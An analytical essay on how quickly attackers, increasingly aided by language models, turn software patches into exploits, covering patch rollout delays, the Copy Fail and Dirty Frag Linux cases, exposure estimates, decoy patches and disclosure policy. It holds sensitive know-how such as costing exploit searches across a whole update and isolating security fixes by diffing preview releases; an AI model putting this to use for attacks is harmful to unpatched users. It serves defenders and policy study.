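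Most quick attacks based on a patch should come 1 to 31 days after publication. The number of flaws exploited in that window grew, with almost as many in six months as in all of 2025. VulnCheck describes early exploitation as steady, with about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. But that total appears to include flaws exploited on or before publication, so a fall in those can hide a rise in the weeks that follow.

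The increase could mean that attackers are using patches faster, but there are other possible explanations. Published PoCs would also lead to attacks in the same weeks. The mix of products changed too. Flaws in content management systems, such as WordPress, made up a third of the exploited flaws in 2026, a larger share than in the past. VulnCheck links much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to security companies that began assigning far more CVE numbers to WordPress plugins.

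All these statistics are based on the first attack, which may be a single intrusion by a careful group. Bilge and Dumitras found that the volume of attacks on their 18 flaws rose after disclosure by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. A zero-day with a negative time-to-exploit can therefore do most of its damage after disclosure, when a patch often exists.

The study's result fits the view that disclosure helps attackers, but it does not show that patches are the cause. Disclosure also brings advisories, technical write-ups and published exploits, often within days of each other. In all 18 cases, someone already had a working exploit that new attackers could have copied. The study ended long before language models made patches easier to analyse.

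### Most flaws never appear in an attack

Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft released nearly 1,000 fixes in September 2026 and more than 1,400 in October, at least about ten times the usual monthly number. Microsoft released another 1,093 in November, taking the year's total past 5,100. The company credits AI with finding many of the flaws. Attackers were already exploiting only one of the October flaws and one of the November flaws when the fixes were released.

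By November 2026, vendors and researchers had obtained CVE numbers for about 95,000 flaws that year. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added 217 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to figures from Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti in Krebs on Security. That is about one addition for every 440 new flaws. This ratio isn't the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, because CISA also adds older flaws and attackers will exploit some of the 2026 flaws in later years.

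CISA's list misses many exploited flaws. It includes a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy. VulnCheck, which runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, saw attackers use 61 of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 against those machines. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. Attacks that nobody detects or reports don't appear on any list, and a skilled group that builds an exploit from a patch and uses it on a few targets is especially likely to escape notice. CISA's list also doesn't record how attackers learned about a flaw.

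Even by VulnCheck's broader count, most flaws have no known attack. The number of newly exploited flaws it recorded in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number of new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months while new CVEs rose by 45%, so the lower percentage does not mean that attackers did less.

Laboratory success rates are therefore a poor predictor of attacks. The best model in Anthropic's test exploited 8 of 21 selected Windows flaws. Even at a tenth of that rate, attackers would have about 190 exploits for the flaws Microsoft fixed in 2026. By October, Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra had counted 26 Microsoft flaws among the year's additions to CISA's list of known exploited flaws. Attackers may not have tried, may have lacked access to the best models, or may already have had all the exploits they needed.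 They may also have succeeded unnoticed. About two-thirds of the year's fixes arrived from September onwards, so many attacks on those flaws may still be to come.

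## Why are systems still unpatched when the exploit arrives?

An exploit built from a patch works only on machines that lack the patch. Some machines always lack it, partly because a fix goes through several steps to reach them. Developers write it, a vendor releases it, and other companies may have to add it to their own products. Each machine then has to download the update, install it and usually restart. Organisations also delay updates on purpose, to check that they work before installing them everywhere.

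### From source code to restart

Firefox shows how long the first of these steps can take. Mozilla's developers put fixes in a public source repository before shipping them. For the 18 fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time from public fix to release was 19 days. During that time anyone could read the fix, but ordinary users could not yet get it in a normal release. An attacker as fast as the best model in the study could have had an exploit about 18 days before Mozilla released the fix.

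Windows users do not have this problem, because Microsoft keeps its source code private. But when vendors share code, a fix released by one may still have to be released by the others. In November 2026 Google fixed a zero-day in Chrome. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the makers of other browsers that use the same code, such as Microsoft's Edge, had to patch it too. Users of those browsers depended on their own vendor to release a fix that Google had already published.

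Next, each machine has to check for the update. A 2006 study of Windows Update by Gkantsidis and colleagues found that 80% of hosts checked for a new patch within 24 hours. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, and it covers only checking for a patch, not installing it.

Companies often control the later steps themselves. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service, sends updates to a small group of a company's devices first, then to more groups. Xiao and colleagues say it typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices and forces a restart on day 11. The restart matters because a running program usually keeps using the old code until it closes, and the core of an operating system closes only when the machine restarts.

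| Stage | Measured delay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Public source change to vendor release | Median of 19 days | 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine |
| Adoption by downstream products | A day in one case, several weeks in another | Two Linux flaws in 2026, described below |
| Check for an update | 24 hours for 80% of hosts | Windows Update, 2006 study |
| Offer of the update to devices | 7 days for 90% of devices | Windows Autopatch |
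| Forced restart | Day 11 | Windows Autopatch |
| Update in place | Under half of devices at 14 days, about three-quarters at 28 | Microsoft's sample of businesses, August 2026 |

The rows cannot be added because they describe different products and some of the periods overlap. The last row is the most useful because it covers everything that happens after a Windows release. It comes from a 5 November 2026 post by Nuno Costa, a director in Microsoft's Windows division. According to a Spanish press report, OKdiario's *Más de 1.100 fallos en un solo parche de Windows*, Costa used diagnostic data from August. In a sample of businesses, fewer than half of the devices had the patch after two weeks, and about one in four still lacked it after four. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) repeats the two-week figure.

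OKdiario points out that Costa did not give the sample size or any figures for home computers. Microsoft was also using the numbers to urge customers to update faster, partly with tools it sells. Still, the result is plausible, and the pace of updating it describes is much slower than the Autopatch schedule, which Xiao and colleagues describe as probably on the fast side.

Microsoft has set a stricter standard for its own staff. *Boosting Windows internally at Microsoft with a transformed approach to patching* gives a target of 95% compliance within 30 days of a security update. A company that met this target could still have one device in 20 unpatched after a month.

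Xiao and colleagues compare the Autopatch schedule with their own tests, in which the best model built eight Windows exploits. The eighth was ready at 17.8 hours, according to OKdiario's reading of the study's chart. Xiao and colleagues conclude that all eight would have been ready before any Windows device received the patch as an update. The schedule they cite does not show that no device would have been updated by then, because seven days is the time needed to reach 90% of devices, and a staged rollout updates some of them earlier. It does support the weaker claim that an attacker working at that speed could have exploits while most devices in such a company were still waiting for the patch.

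### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two Linux cases from the spring of 2026 show how much can happen before a fix reaches any customer. Developers maintain the Linux kernel in public, but most people get it from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which packages it with other software. Both cases involved flaws that let an ordinary user gain root access, meaning full administrative control of the machine.

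InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* gives the dates for the first case. The security company Theori reported the flaw, which it named Copy Fail, to the kernel's security team on 23 March. Developers had proposed and reviewed patches by 25 March, and a fix entered the main public source code on 1 April. Theori disclosed the flaw on 29 April and published a short exploit that worked unchanged on four distributions. Major distributions began shipping fixes over the following days.

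The fix had therefore been public for 28 days when Theori announced the flaw. InfoQ mentions no attacks in that period, so the gap may have done no harm. But the announcement put users at greater risk, because anyone could now run an exploit and many distributions had not yet shipped an update. Until they did, users could protect themselves by disabling the faulty part of the kernel.

The second case is Dirty Frag, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim's name for a combination of two flaws of the same general kind as Copy Fail. Kim reported it to the Linux security team under an embargo that ran until 12 May. But by 7 May, a kernel maintainer had already put a fix for one of the flaws in the public source code for the kernel's networking code.

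According to *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026), a message to a public security mailing list, the security developer Brad Spengler publicly remarked that the change belonged to the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk then read the change, recognised that the flaw could give an ordinary user root access, and built an exploit. SiCk published it on 7 May as Copy Fail 2, and reported having had no contact with anyone inside the embargo, no access to Kim's work and no knowledge of the 12 May date.

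This is SiCk's own account, but the exploit is consistent with it. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Copy Fail 2 uses only one of the two flaws in Dirty Frag, the one the public change had fixed. Someone working from Kim's unpublished research might have used both. SiCk also told iTnews that the discovery did not involve AI. Spengler's remark probably saved a lot of work, because it identified one security fix among the many ordinary changes that kernel developers publish.

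It is unclear whether SiCk's exploit ended the embargo. Kim published the details of Dirty Frag the same day, five days early. iTnews quotes the explanation that "an unrelated third-party" had broken the embargo, and identifies SiCk's work as the breach. InfoQ reports that Kim wrote only that external factors had broken it and that the maintainers of the distributions' security mailing list then asked him to publish. Neither explanation names anyone. SiCk described Copy Fail 2 as "at least one" of the items in circulation, so there may have been others, and argued that someone who never joined an embargo cannot break it. The messages do establish that a public fix was enough for an outsider to build an exploit before the planned date.

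Kim also wrote that no patch existed on 7 May. This seems to contradict SiCk, but Kim may have meant that users had no complete update to install. InfoQ dates the fix for the second flaw to 10 May, so even someone who had copied the public change into their own kernel would have been only partly protected.

In *Re*, a reply to SiCk on the same mailing list, James (2026) said the case reveals a lot about how quickly people go from fixes to exploits. The case is weaker evidence about speed than James suggests, because SiCk's timeline omits when the fix appeared and how long the exploit took to build.

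AlmaLinux offered test versions of a patched kernel on the day of Kim's disclosure and released production updates the next day. Other distributions had more to prepare. Dirty Frag affected every Ubuntu release back to 14.04, and a distribution that supports several old kernels may have to adapt and test the fix for each one.

Users who could not update immediately could disable three kernel components instead. But two of them support IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the third supports AFS, a file-sharing system. Organisations that relied on either had to either lose the service or remain exposed. Users who had only followed the earlier advice for Copy Fail were still vulnerable, because that advice was to disable a different component.

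### How much exposure an early exploit adds

Microsoft's August sample allows a rough estimate of how much a faster exploit increases defenders' exposure, measured in machine-days. One machine-day is one day that one machine spends unpatched while an exploit exists.

Microsoft's figures give only two points on the curve, so the path between them has to be assumed. Suppose that the share of patched machines rises in a straight line from zero at release to 50% on day 14, and then in another straight line to 75% on day 28. The share still unpatched on day t is then

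u(t) = 1 − t/28 from day 0 to day 14, and

u(t) = 3/4 − t/56 from day 14 to day 28.

If the exploit arrives on day a, the exposure per machine up to day 28 is the area under this curve from day a onwards:

E(a) = ∫ u(t) dt, from t = a to t = 28.

Because the lines are straight, averages are enough to calculate the exposure. Between days 14 and 28, the unpatched share falls from 50% to 25%, averaging 37.5%. Over 14 days, that is 5.25 machine-days per machine, which is the total exposure if the exploit arrives on day 14. If it arrives on day 1, the 13 days before day 14 also count. The unpatched share falls from about 96% to 50% over those days, which adds about 9.5 machine-days, for a total of about 14.8.

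An exploit that arrives 13 days earlier would therefore almost triple the exposure of a company with 1,000 machines, from 5,250 machine-days to about 14,800, even if the company did not change how it patches.

The straight lines are an assumption, but if the two points are right, the true exposure cannot be far outside the following range. It is smallest if half of the machines install the patch immediately and another quarter install it just after day 14. It is largest if no machine installs the patch before day 14 and the next quarter all wait until day 28. The table compares these limits with the straight-line estimate.

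| Exploit arrives | Smallest exposure | Straight-line estimate | Largest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10 | 14.8 | 20 |
| Day 7 | 7 | 9.6 | 14 |
| Day 14 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 7 |

All figures are machine-days per machine up to day 28. Moving the exploit from day 14 to day 1 multiplies the exposure by between roughly two and nearly five, whatever the path between the two points. The true figures are probably somewhat higher than those in the table, because fewer than half of the machines in Microsoft's sample had the patch on day 14.

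Faster patching greatly reduces exposure. If every device in a company runs the old code until a forced restart on day 11, an exploit that arrives on day 1 exposes each machine for 10 days, and one that arrives on day 14 exposes none. The straight-line company has more exposure in both cases, mainly because so many of its machines are still unpatched after the second week.

The estimate also stops at day 28, when a quarter of the machines are still unpatched. If they all stayed that way for another 60 days, they would add an average of 15 unpatched days per machine across the company, about as much as the first four weeks. WannaCry began to spread 59 days after Microsoft released its patch, so the machines patched last can matter more than a few days' difference among those patched early.

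Machine-days measure attackers' opportunity rather than the damage they do. Most flaws never appear in a known attack, and a laptop that few outsiders can reach is a harder target than a server on the open internet. Attackers could use Copy Fail and Dirty Frag only on machines where they could already run programs. An organisation that patches its most exposed machines first can therefore reduce its risk by more than the machine-day totals suggest.

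### Why organisations wait

Updates sometimes break things. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* reports that Microsoft had to release an emergency patch to repair what its September 2026 updates had broken. Smaller faults are common enough that Microsoft lists them in its release notes. After one update, connections to remote applications could fail, and Microsoft's *windows message center* describes a later security update that addressed the problem.

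A company with thousands of machines has good reason to let others find the faults in a new update first. Mynavi News' *MicrosoftがWindows更新は「2日以内」を推奨、AIで攻撃が高速化* (2026) describes how businesses made this a policy. Attackers needed time to build an exploit from the limited information in the release notes, so companies used that time to watch for problems and installed the update once it seemed safe. The policy depends on exploits taking longer to build than companies wait. If attackers need only hours or days, a company that waits two weeks avoids some bad updates but can be attacked before it installs the fix.

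Many companies also run in-house software that nobody else has tested with the update. HotHardware's *Microsoft Smashes Patch Tuesday Record With 974 Security Fixes* warns that skipping compatibility tests on these programs can be a serious mistake, although it advises most home users to install updates as soon as possible. Microsoft accepts on its Windows blog that many organisations need to assess the risk, check the updates and decide what order to deploy them in. It offers optional preview releases, but these contain only the changes unrelated to security, so customers can't test the security fixes in advance. Including those fixes would also let attackers study them early.

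The need to restart can also delay patching. Restarting an office laptop takes a few minutes, but a server may have to stop serving customers while it restarts. Microsoft's hotpatching reduces the number of interruptions by changing a running system without restarting it. According to OKdiario, it requires certain business licences, and a full update with a restart still arrives every three months.

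The volume of fixes has made all this harder. KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports security experts' warnings that releases as large as Microsoft's recent ones strain the teams that must test them. Other vendors add to the load. In the first half of November, Google fixed 213 flaws in one Chrome release, Adobe fixed at least 110 across its products, and Mozilla fixed almost 100 in Firefox.

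Microsoft delivers Windows fixes in cumulative updates that also contain the earlier repairs. A company can therefore get a thousand fixes in far fewer installations, but it cannot easily install only the urgent ones. Tyler Reguly of Fortra advised companies to start with the 26 Microsoft flaws that CISA had added to its list that year. Fixing one in Windows itself means installing the whole update. If one change in the update breaks an important program, a company that postpones the update also goes without every other fix in it. Costa therefore advised customers to prioritise devices instead of fixes, starting with systems that face the internet, those that manage users' identities, and the most valuable machines.

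Microsoft now wants customers to shorten the wait. Help Net Security's *Microsoft is rewriting Windows patch guidance because of AI* (2026) lists the settings that the company recommended in July 2026:

- a deferral, the time before a device receives the update, of fewer than three days;
- a deadline for installing it of zero or one day;
- a grace period of no more than two days.

If these periods ran in full, one after another, the last devices would finish updating about five days after release. An exploit that arrived on day 1 would then cause at most about four days of exposure per machine, less than a third of the straight-line estimate. The recommendation gives customers less time to notice a bad update, and they suffer most of the harm if one gets through. Microsoft does not ask customers to update every device equally fast. According to Mynavi News, it suggests starting with a small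 number of devices that attackers could reach directly and then widening the rollout.

### Devices outside the monthly routine

Much of this advice assumes a computer that can install an update within days. Xiao and colleagues note that industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household equipment are often slower or harder to patch. Some can stop for maintenance only at fixed times, some run software that only the manufacturer can change, and others must keep running under contract. On many Android phones, a Linux kernel fix has to pass through Google, a chip maker and the phone's manufacturer before it reaches the owner.

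These products may account for a large part of the damage. Chris Goettl, whose company Ivanti sells patch-management software, said that roughly four in ten of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in operating systems, software on office computers, browsers and server platforms, where continuous patching can fix them quickly. Another 44% were in IT management products and edge devices, such as the firewalls and remote-access equipment that connect a company to the internet. An organisation could follow Microsoft's new schedule exactly and still have unpatched equipment where attackers first reach its network.

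Systems can also stay unpatched because they are too old to run the current software. In November 2026 Apple adapted one of its fixes for iOS 18, an older version of its phone software, which helped people whose devices could not run the latest version. Lee Neely of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommended setting a date to replace such devices and checking that every device had installed the fixes. Vendors eventually stop patching older versions. Microsoft ended security patches for Office 2021 on 13 October 2026, so people still using it can study the fixes for newer versions but have no patch to install if theirs has the same flaw.

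## Can a vendor ship a fix without revealing the flaw?

If customers take weeks to install a patch, a vendor has good reason to make the flaw harder to find from the patch. It can't hide the flaw completely, because a fix has to make the new version handle at least one dangerous input differently from the old one, and anyone who can run both versions has a chance of finding that input. The vendor can slow the search down, or try to leave fewer machines vulnerable by the time someone finds the input.

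Making a patch unreadable would not stop every attacker. In a small comparison by Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 crashed 18 of 20 programs when it had the patched version and 11 when it didn't. Hiding the patches completely would therefore have prevented only 7 of the 18 crashes.

### Making the patch harder to read

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to analyse. Brumley and colleagues suggested in 2008 that vendors could obfuscate each new version until it differed from the old one almost everywhere. This would have defeated their own method, because the comparison tool they used would have reported too many changes to pick out the new check.

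They were less sure that obfuscation would defeat anyone else. For example, a vendor could replace an instruction that multiplies a number by two with one that shifts its binary digits one place to the left. That defeats a tool that compares instructions, but not one that analyzes what the instructions do. Heavier obfuscation might defeat better tools, but it can slow the program down, which customers are unlikely to accept. The vendor also has to decide how much obfuscation is enough without knowing which tools attackers have.

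Language models make that decision harder. The updates that Wijayadi and colleagues used contained many unrelated changes, which did little to protect the programs, although nobody had designed those changes to mislead.

In *Ghost Patches* (2017), Jeffrey Avery and Eugene Spafford proposed that vendors ship decoys alongside the real fix. The decoys are checks for flaws that don't exist, which look like security repairs but don't change the program's results. In their trial, decoys made an automated analysis take up to 14 times as long, with no statistically significant effect on the program's speed.

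An attacker can expose a decoy by testing it, because an input that the fake check rejects does no harm in the unpatched version. The 2008 method already included such a test to discard false leads, so decoys only add more of the same work. With nine decoys for every real fix, the attacker has ten candidates to test instead of one. Mythos Preview produced its first Windows PoC in 31 minutes. The 14-fold slowdown may not apply to language models, but even if it did, the PoC would take about seven hours, and most machines would still be unpatched that soon after a release.

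The vendor also has to test each decoy and maintain it for years, and a decoy could introduce a real flaw. Decoys mislead the engineers who read patches to write signatures that detect attacks, unless the vendor privately tells them which checks are real. Open-source projects would struggle to use decoys because their developers review changes in public.

### Saying less about the fix

Publishing less is cheaper than disguising code. A vendor can ship a fix without mentioning it, or announce it with few details.

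A silent fix is easiest to hide among many ordinary changes. Few commits to the Linux kernel are security fixes, so leaving the word "security" out of the commit message makes a fix harder to spot. A public remark can suddenly remove that protection, as one developer's did by drawing attention to the Dirty Frag fix. Omitting the label helps less on Patch Tuesday, because everyone already knows the update contains security fixes.

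The harm from releasing a fix silently depends on how customers update. People whose browser updates itself don't have to judge whether a fix is urgent, so they lose little if nobody mentions it. An administrator deciding which servers to restart tonight needs to know which fixes are urgent. Silent release is therefore easier to defend for products that update automatically, although security teams still lack the information they need to detect attacks on machines that missed the update.

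Vendors more often publish a sparse advisory than say nothing at all. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox fix but restricts access to the report that describes the bug. Xiao and colleagues gave their models neither that report nor the text of the advisory, and the best model still produced PoCs for most of the flaws. In the other tests, a written description helped an agent that could run only the old version, but not one that could run both the old and the patched versions. Withholding a description probably slows attackers most when they have little other information.

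Withholding details can also mislead customers. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) objects to Microsoft's entry for a SharePoint flaw that scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could be exploited without logging in. Microsoft listed the exploit maturity as unknown, even though the Initiative had given the company a working exploit after a hacking contest. This may have been an oversight rather than a decision to withhold information. Either way, a customer who used that field to decide what to install first would have underestimated the danger.

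Vendors can try to give the details of a flaw only to defenders. Microsoft does this through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), so that makers of security products can have protections ready when a patch comes out. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) presents the programme as a way to protect customers until they have installed the update. But every additional recipient could leak the details. In 2012 Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech from the programme for breaching its confidentiality agreement.

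### Hiding one fix among a thousand

Very large updates might hide important fixes among the rest. IT之家's *微软回应称 Win11 安全未恶化，只是 AI 找出了更多漏洞* (2026) lists 93 Windows fixes for January 2026 and 1,123 for October, though Tom's Guide puts the October figure at 1,102. An attacker who picked 20 fixes at random would have had about a 22% chance of including a given fix in January, but less than 2% in October.

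But attackers don't have to pick at random, and they may be able to afford all of them. Anthropic spent about $2,200 searching for PoCs for 21 Windows flaws, or about $105 per flaw. It spent $15,700 on exploits for the same flaws, or about $750 per flaw. The table applies those rates to the October update.

| What the attacker attempts | Flaws | Rate per flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A PoC for every Windows flaw | About 1,100 | $105 | $115,000 |
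| A PoC for every critical flaw, in any Microsoft product | 78 | $105 | $8,200 |
| An exploit for every Windows flaw | About 1,100 | $750 | $825,000 |

These totals are rough. Xiao and colleagues tested only one class of flaw, which lets someone who can already run programs on a machine gain higher privileges. According to Tom's Guide, 670 of the 1,413 flaws that Microsoft fixed across its products in October belonged to that class. Most of the critical flaws were of other kinds, so the second row is the least reliable. The models had three attempts at each flaw, and a different number would change both the cost and the success rate. The costs cover only fees for using the model, but three attempts at 1,100 flaws would take 3,300 runs, each needing a Windows machine that it could crash.

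The researchers had also matched the changed files to each flaw beforehand. The algorithm presented at Recon can link about 70% of Microsoft's flaws to particular changes, which would be about 770 of the October flaws. It might do worse when one file contains dozens of fixes. But attackers can skip some of this matching, because a crash that happens only in the old version is useful to them even without its CVE number. Defenders need the number to connect an attack with an advisory.

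Even if the true cost of the PoCs were five times higher, a government agency or a large criminal group could probably afford it. Attackers can also narrow the search by using Microsoft's advisories, which give each flaw's type and severity, and its preview updates. Help Net Security's *Microsoft demystifies how Windows updates work* (2026) explains that each monthly update includes the non-security changes from an optional preview released about two weeks earlier. Comparing the preview with the monthly update should therefore show far fewer changes unrelated to security.

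There was no sign in September that attackers were working through an entire update. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, whom CyberScoop quotes on that month's 974 fixes, had not yet seen active exploits rise with the number of fixes. This could be because large updates hide individual fixes, or because attackers had enough other exploits. Childs was also writing on the day of the release, so attackers had had little time to study that update.

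### Giving everyone the patch at once

A staggered release gives a head start to attackers who download the patch early. Brumley and colleagues proposed two ways to remove it.

In one encryption scheme, the vendor encrypts the patch and distributes it over several hours or days, during which nobody can read or install it. Once most machines have a copy, the vendor broadcasts a short key, and they can all decrypt and install the patch at the same time. A 128-bit key is 16 bytes, so sending it to a billion machines would use 16 gigabytes of data, about as much as 80 copies of a 200-megabyte patch.

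The delay has a drawback. Suppose machines check for patches at a steady rate and 80% have done so after 24 hours, as in the 2006 study of Windows Update. Suppose also that they install the patch immediately, and that an attacker needs six hours to turn it into an exploit. With ordinary distribution, 80% of machines are unpatched when the exploit arrives and 20% are still unpatched at the end of the day. The average over those 18 hours is 50%, so a machine is exposed for 9 hours on average.

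Holding back the key for 24 hours avoids this exposure. But without encryption, 40% of machines would have been patched on average over that day, so the delay gives anyone who already knew about the flaw an average of 9.6 more hours to attack each machine. Under these assumptions, encryption removes about as much exposure to attackers who learn from the patch as it adds to attackers who already knew about the flaw. It therefore makes more sense for a flaw that nobody is exploiting than for a zero-day. Brumley and colleagues recognised this problem and left open whether vendors should encrypt a patch when a few attackers already have an exploit.

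They also proposed delivering patches through a peer-to-peer network, in which each machine that receives part of a patch passes it to others. Gkantsidis and colleagues had suggested this to reduce the load on Microsoft's servers. It could also speed up delivery, but Brumley and colleagues doubted that it would be fast enough, because their method could sometimes produce an exploit within minutes. Neither scheme reaches machines that are switched off or disconnected.

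More importantly, equal access does not make anyone install a patch. Eric Rescorla's *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003) tracked servers affected by flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, after its developers had published the fix for everyone. Two weeks after the announcement, more than two-thirds of the servers were still vulnerable. The businesses in Microsoft's August 2026 sample were also slow to update. Encrypting a patch could lengthen the delay, because companies that test patches first couldn't start until the key arrived.

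### Getting the fix installed sooner

A vendor can instead accept that its patch is readable and concentrate on getting it installed. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one, according to Xiao and colleagues. If fixes enter the public code evenly over time and each ships in the next update, the average wait for a release falls from about 15 days to 3.5. An attacker can still read the code during that wait, which gives the fastest models ample time to build an exploit. Mozilla can also release an urgent fix without waiting for the next scheduled update.

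Hotpatching lets Windows security updates take effect without waiting for a restart. Help Net Security's *Microsoft flips Windows Autopatch to default hotpatch security updates* (2026) reports that Microsoft made it the default in May 2026 for eligible devices managed through its Autopatch service. Companies can opt out, and the default doesn't override their existing update policies. Microsoft says hotpatching can help organisations get 90% of their devices up to date in half the time.

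Hotpatching still requires a restart for quarterly updates, which came in April, July and October. By IT之家's count, Microsoft fixed 2,495 Windows flaws from July to October, and 1,536 of the fixes (62%) came in the two months that required a restart. Customers who used hotpatching therefore still had to restart for the largest update of the year. Hotpatches also contain only security fixes, so they may be easier for an attacker to study than a full update.

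On 25 October 2026 Microsoft issued an emergency fix for a flaw in how its .NET software handles compressed data. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that proof-of-concept code was available but that there was no known exploitation. An emergency release reaches customers sooner, but attackers can infer from it that the vendor considers the fix urgent. The update may also contain few other changes, which would make the fix easier to find than in a monthly release.

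If customers are still slow to update, vendors and employers can force them. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises companies to use Conditional Access, which can block a device from company systems until it has the required update. This gives employees a strong reason to restart their computers, but a device may also lose access if the update fails.

Haste also increases the damage from a faulty update. Microsoft's September 2026 updates broke some companies' remote connections, and its October update left some Windows 11 users unable to switch on Smart App Control, a security feature that blocks untrusted programs. An optional preview update in late October fixed both problems, but customers who didn't install it had to wait for the November update.

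Microsoft's July post describes several measures meant to reduce this risk. Autopatch uses reliability signals to contain a faulty update before it spreads. Known Issue Rollback lets customers reverse the change that caused a problem while keeping the rest of the update. Microsoft also uses AI to propose fixes and choose which tests to run on them, with people reviewing the code. These measures make it less risky to install a patch quickly, but they don't make the patch harder to read.

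Faster updates can't help if attackers have the exploit before the fix is released. The developers of PHP, a programming language used on many web servers, fixed two flaws on 21 October after attackers had been exploiting them for several days. Help Net Security notes that administrators had to restart the web server as well as install the update. In a May note to customers, Microsoft (2026) gave detecting and containing attacks quickly the same importance as patching quickly. It also recommended connecting fewer systems to the internet and dividing networks so that one compromised machine does less harm.

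### Leaving fewer flaws to fix

Xiao and colleagues argue that reducing the number of flaws is a more durable solution, and they recommend rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Many serious flaws occur because a program reads or writes outside a block of memory, or keeps using a block after releasing it. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and the program checks for others as it runs.

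Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after its developers began writing more of the new code in memory-safe languages. They did not have to replace all the old code first. Rewriting an established program is slow and can introduce new mistakes. Programs in Rust, one such language, also often contain sections where the programmer has turned off some of the protections.

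A memory-safe language would not have prevented the 2006 backslash flaw. The old filter followed its instructions correctly, but its programmers had forgotten a way of writing an address. A patch for that kind of mistake would reveal the flaw just as clearly if the code were written in Rust.

Other defences make memory flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Microsoft's Control Flow Guard checks that the destination is valid before a program makes certain jumps. A hardware shadow stack keeps a protected copy of the addresses that functions will return to, and the processor stops the program if an address no longer matches its copy. An attacker who reads a patch may still be able to crash the program but do nothing more, as often happened when Wijayadi and colleagues added standard protections to their test programs.

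These defences don't stop attacks that change a program's data, such as a record of who has administrator rights, without redirecting the program. Older devices may also lack the necessary hardware.

### The dispute over disclosure

Security researchers have long disagreed about how much to publish about a flaw and when. Those who favour withholding details argue that many attackers can copy an exploit but can't write one, so withholding an explanation gives customers more time to patch. Those who favour publication reply that skilled attackers can read the patch anyway, while most defenders lack the time to do so. Both arguments can be right, each about different attackers, which is one reason economists have tried to measure the effects of publication.

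Rescorla questioned whether researchers should even look for flaws in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). His argument can be written as a simple condition. Let p be the chance that attackers would otherwise have found a flaw themselves, A the damage they would then have done, and B the damage from attacks that follow disclosure. Finding and disclosing the flaw reduces harm if

pA > B.

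For example, if A is four times B, disclosure helps when p is above 25%. Rescorla found no clear evidence that years of finding and fixing flaws had noticeably reduced the number remaining. If there are very many flaws, two people are unlikely to find the same one, so p is small and disclosure may do more harm than good.

AI affects both sides of this condition. It raises B if attackers can turn patches into exploits faster, and it raises p if several people using similar models find the same flaws. The crashes that GPT-5.6 produced without seeing a patch suggest that p may no longer be small. However, a crash is not an attack, and the researchers had chosen programs they knew contained a flaw.

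Arora, Telang and Xu (*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, 2008) modelled a vendor that bears only part of the damage its customers suffer. Such a vendor typically releases a patch later than would be best for society, and a threat to publish the flaw on a fixed date can make it release the patch sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, 2010) examined vendors' records. They found that, at any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release the patch once the flaw was public.

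In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used decoy computers to count attacks. Attacks rose sharply and then declined when a vendor patched a flaw that had not been public, but fell when the flaw was already public. This supports the view that patches themselves inform attackers. But a patch usually comes with an advisory, so people comparing old and new code may not account for the whole rise. The data are also more than 20 years old.

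In 2026 the dispute centered on a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse, who published a series of exploits for unpatched Windows flaws. Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026) reports that one, for a claimed flaw in Windows Defender, appeared immediately after Microsoft's June patches. The researcher promised more for July's Patch Tuesday. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026) calls the alarm among Microsoft and many defenders understandable, but also reports that several leading figures in the field were concerned about Microsoft's decision in May to invoke its Digital Crimes Unit. Researchers who fear legal action may be less willing to report flaws to the vendor.

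Coordinated disclosure requires deciding how long to withhold the details of a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team usually waits until 30 days after the patch to publish technical details, so that customers have time to update.

The case for shortening the 90-day embargo depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in one private collection within a year. At a steady rate, that is about 1.4% in 90 days, so a long embargo carried little risk of a second discovery. If AI raised the rate fifty-fold, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would be about 52% over 90 days and 11% over 14 days.

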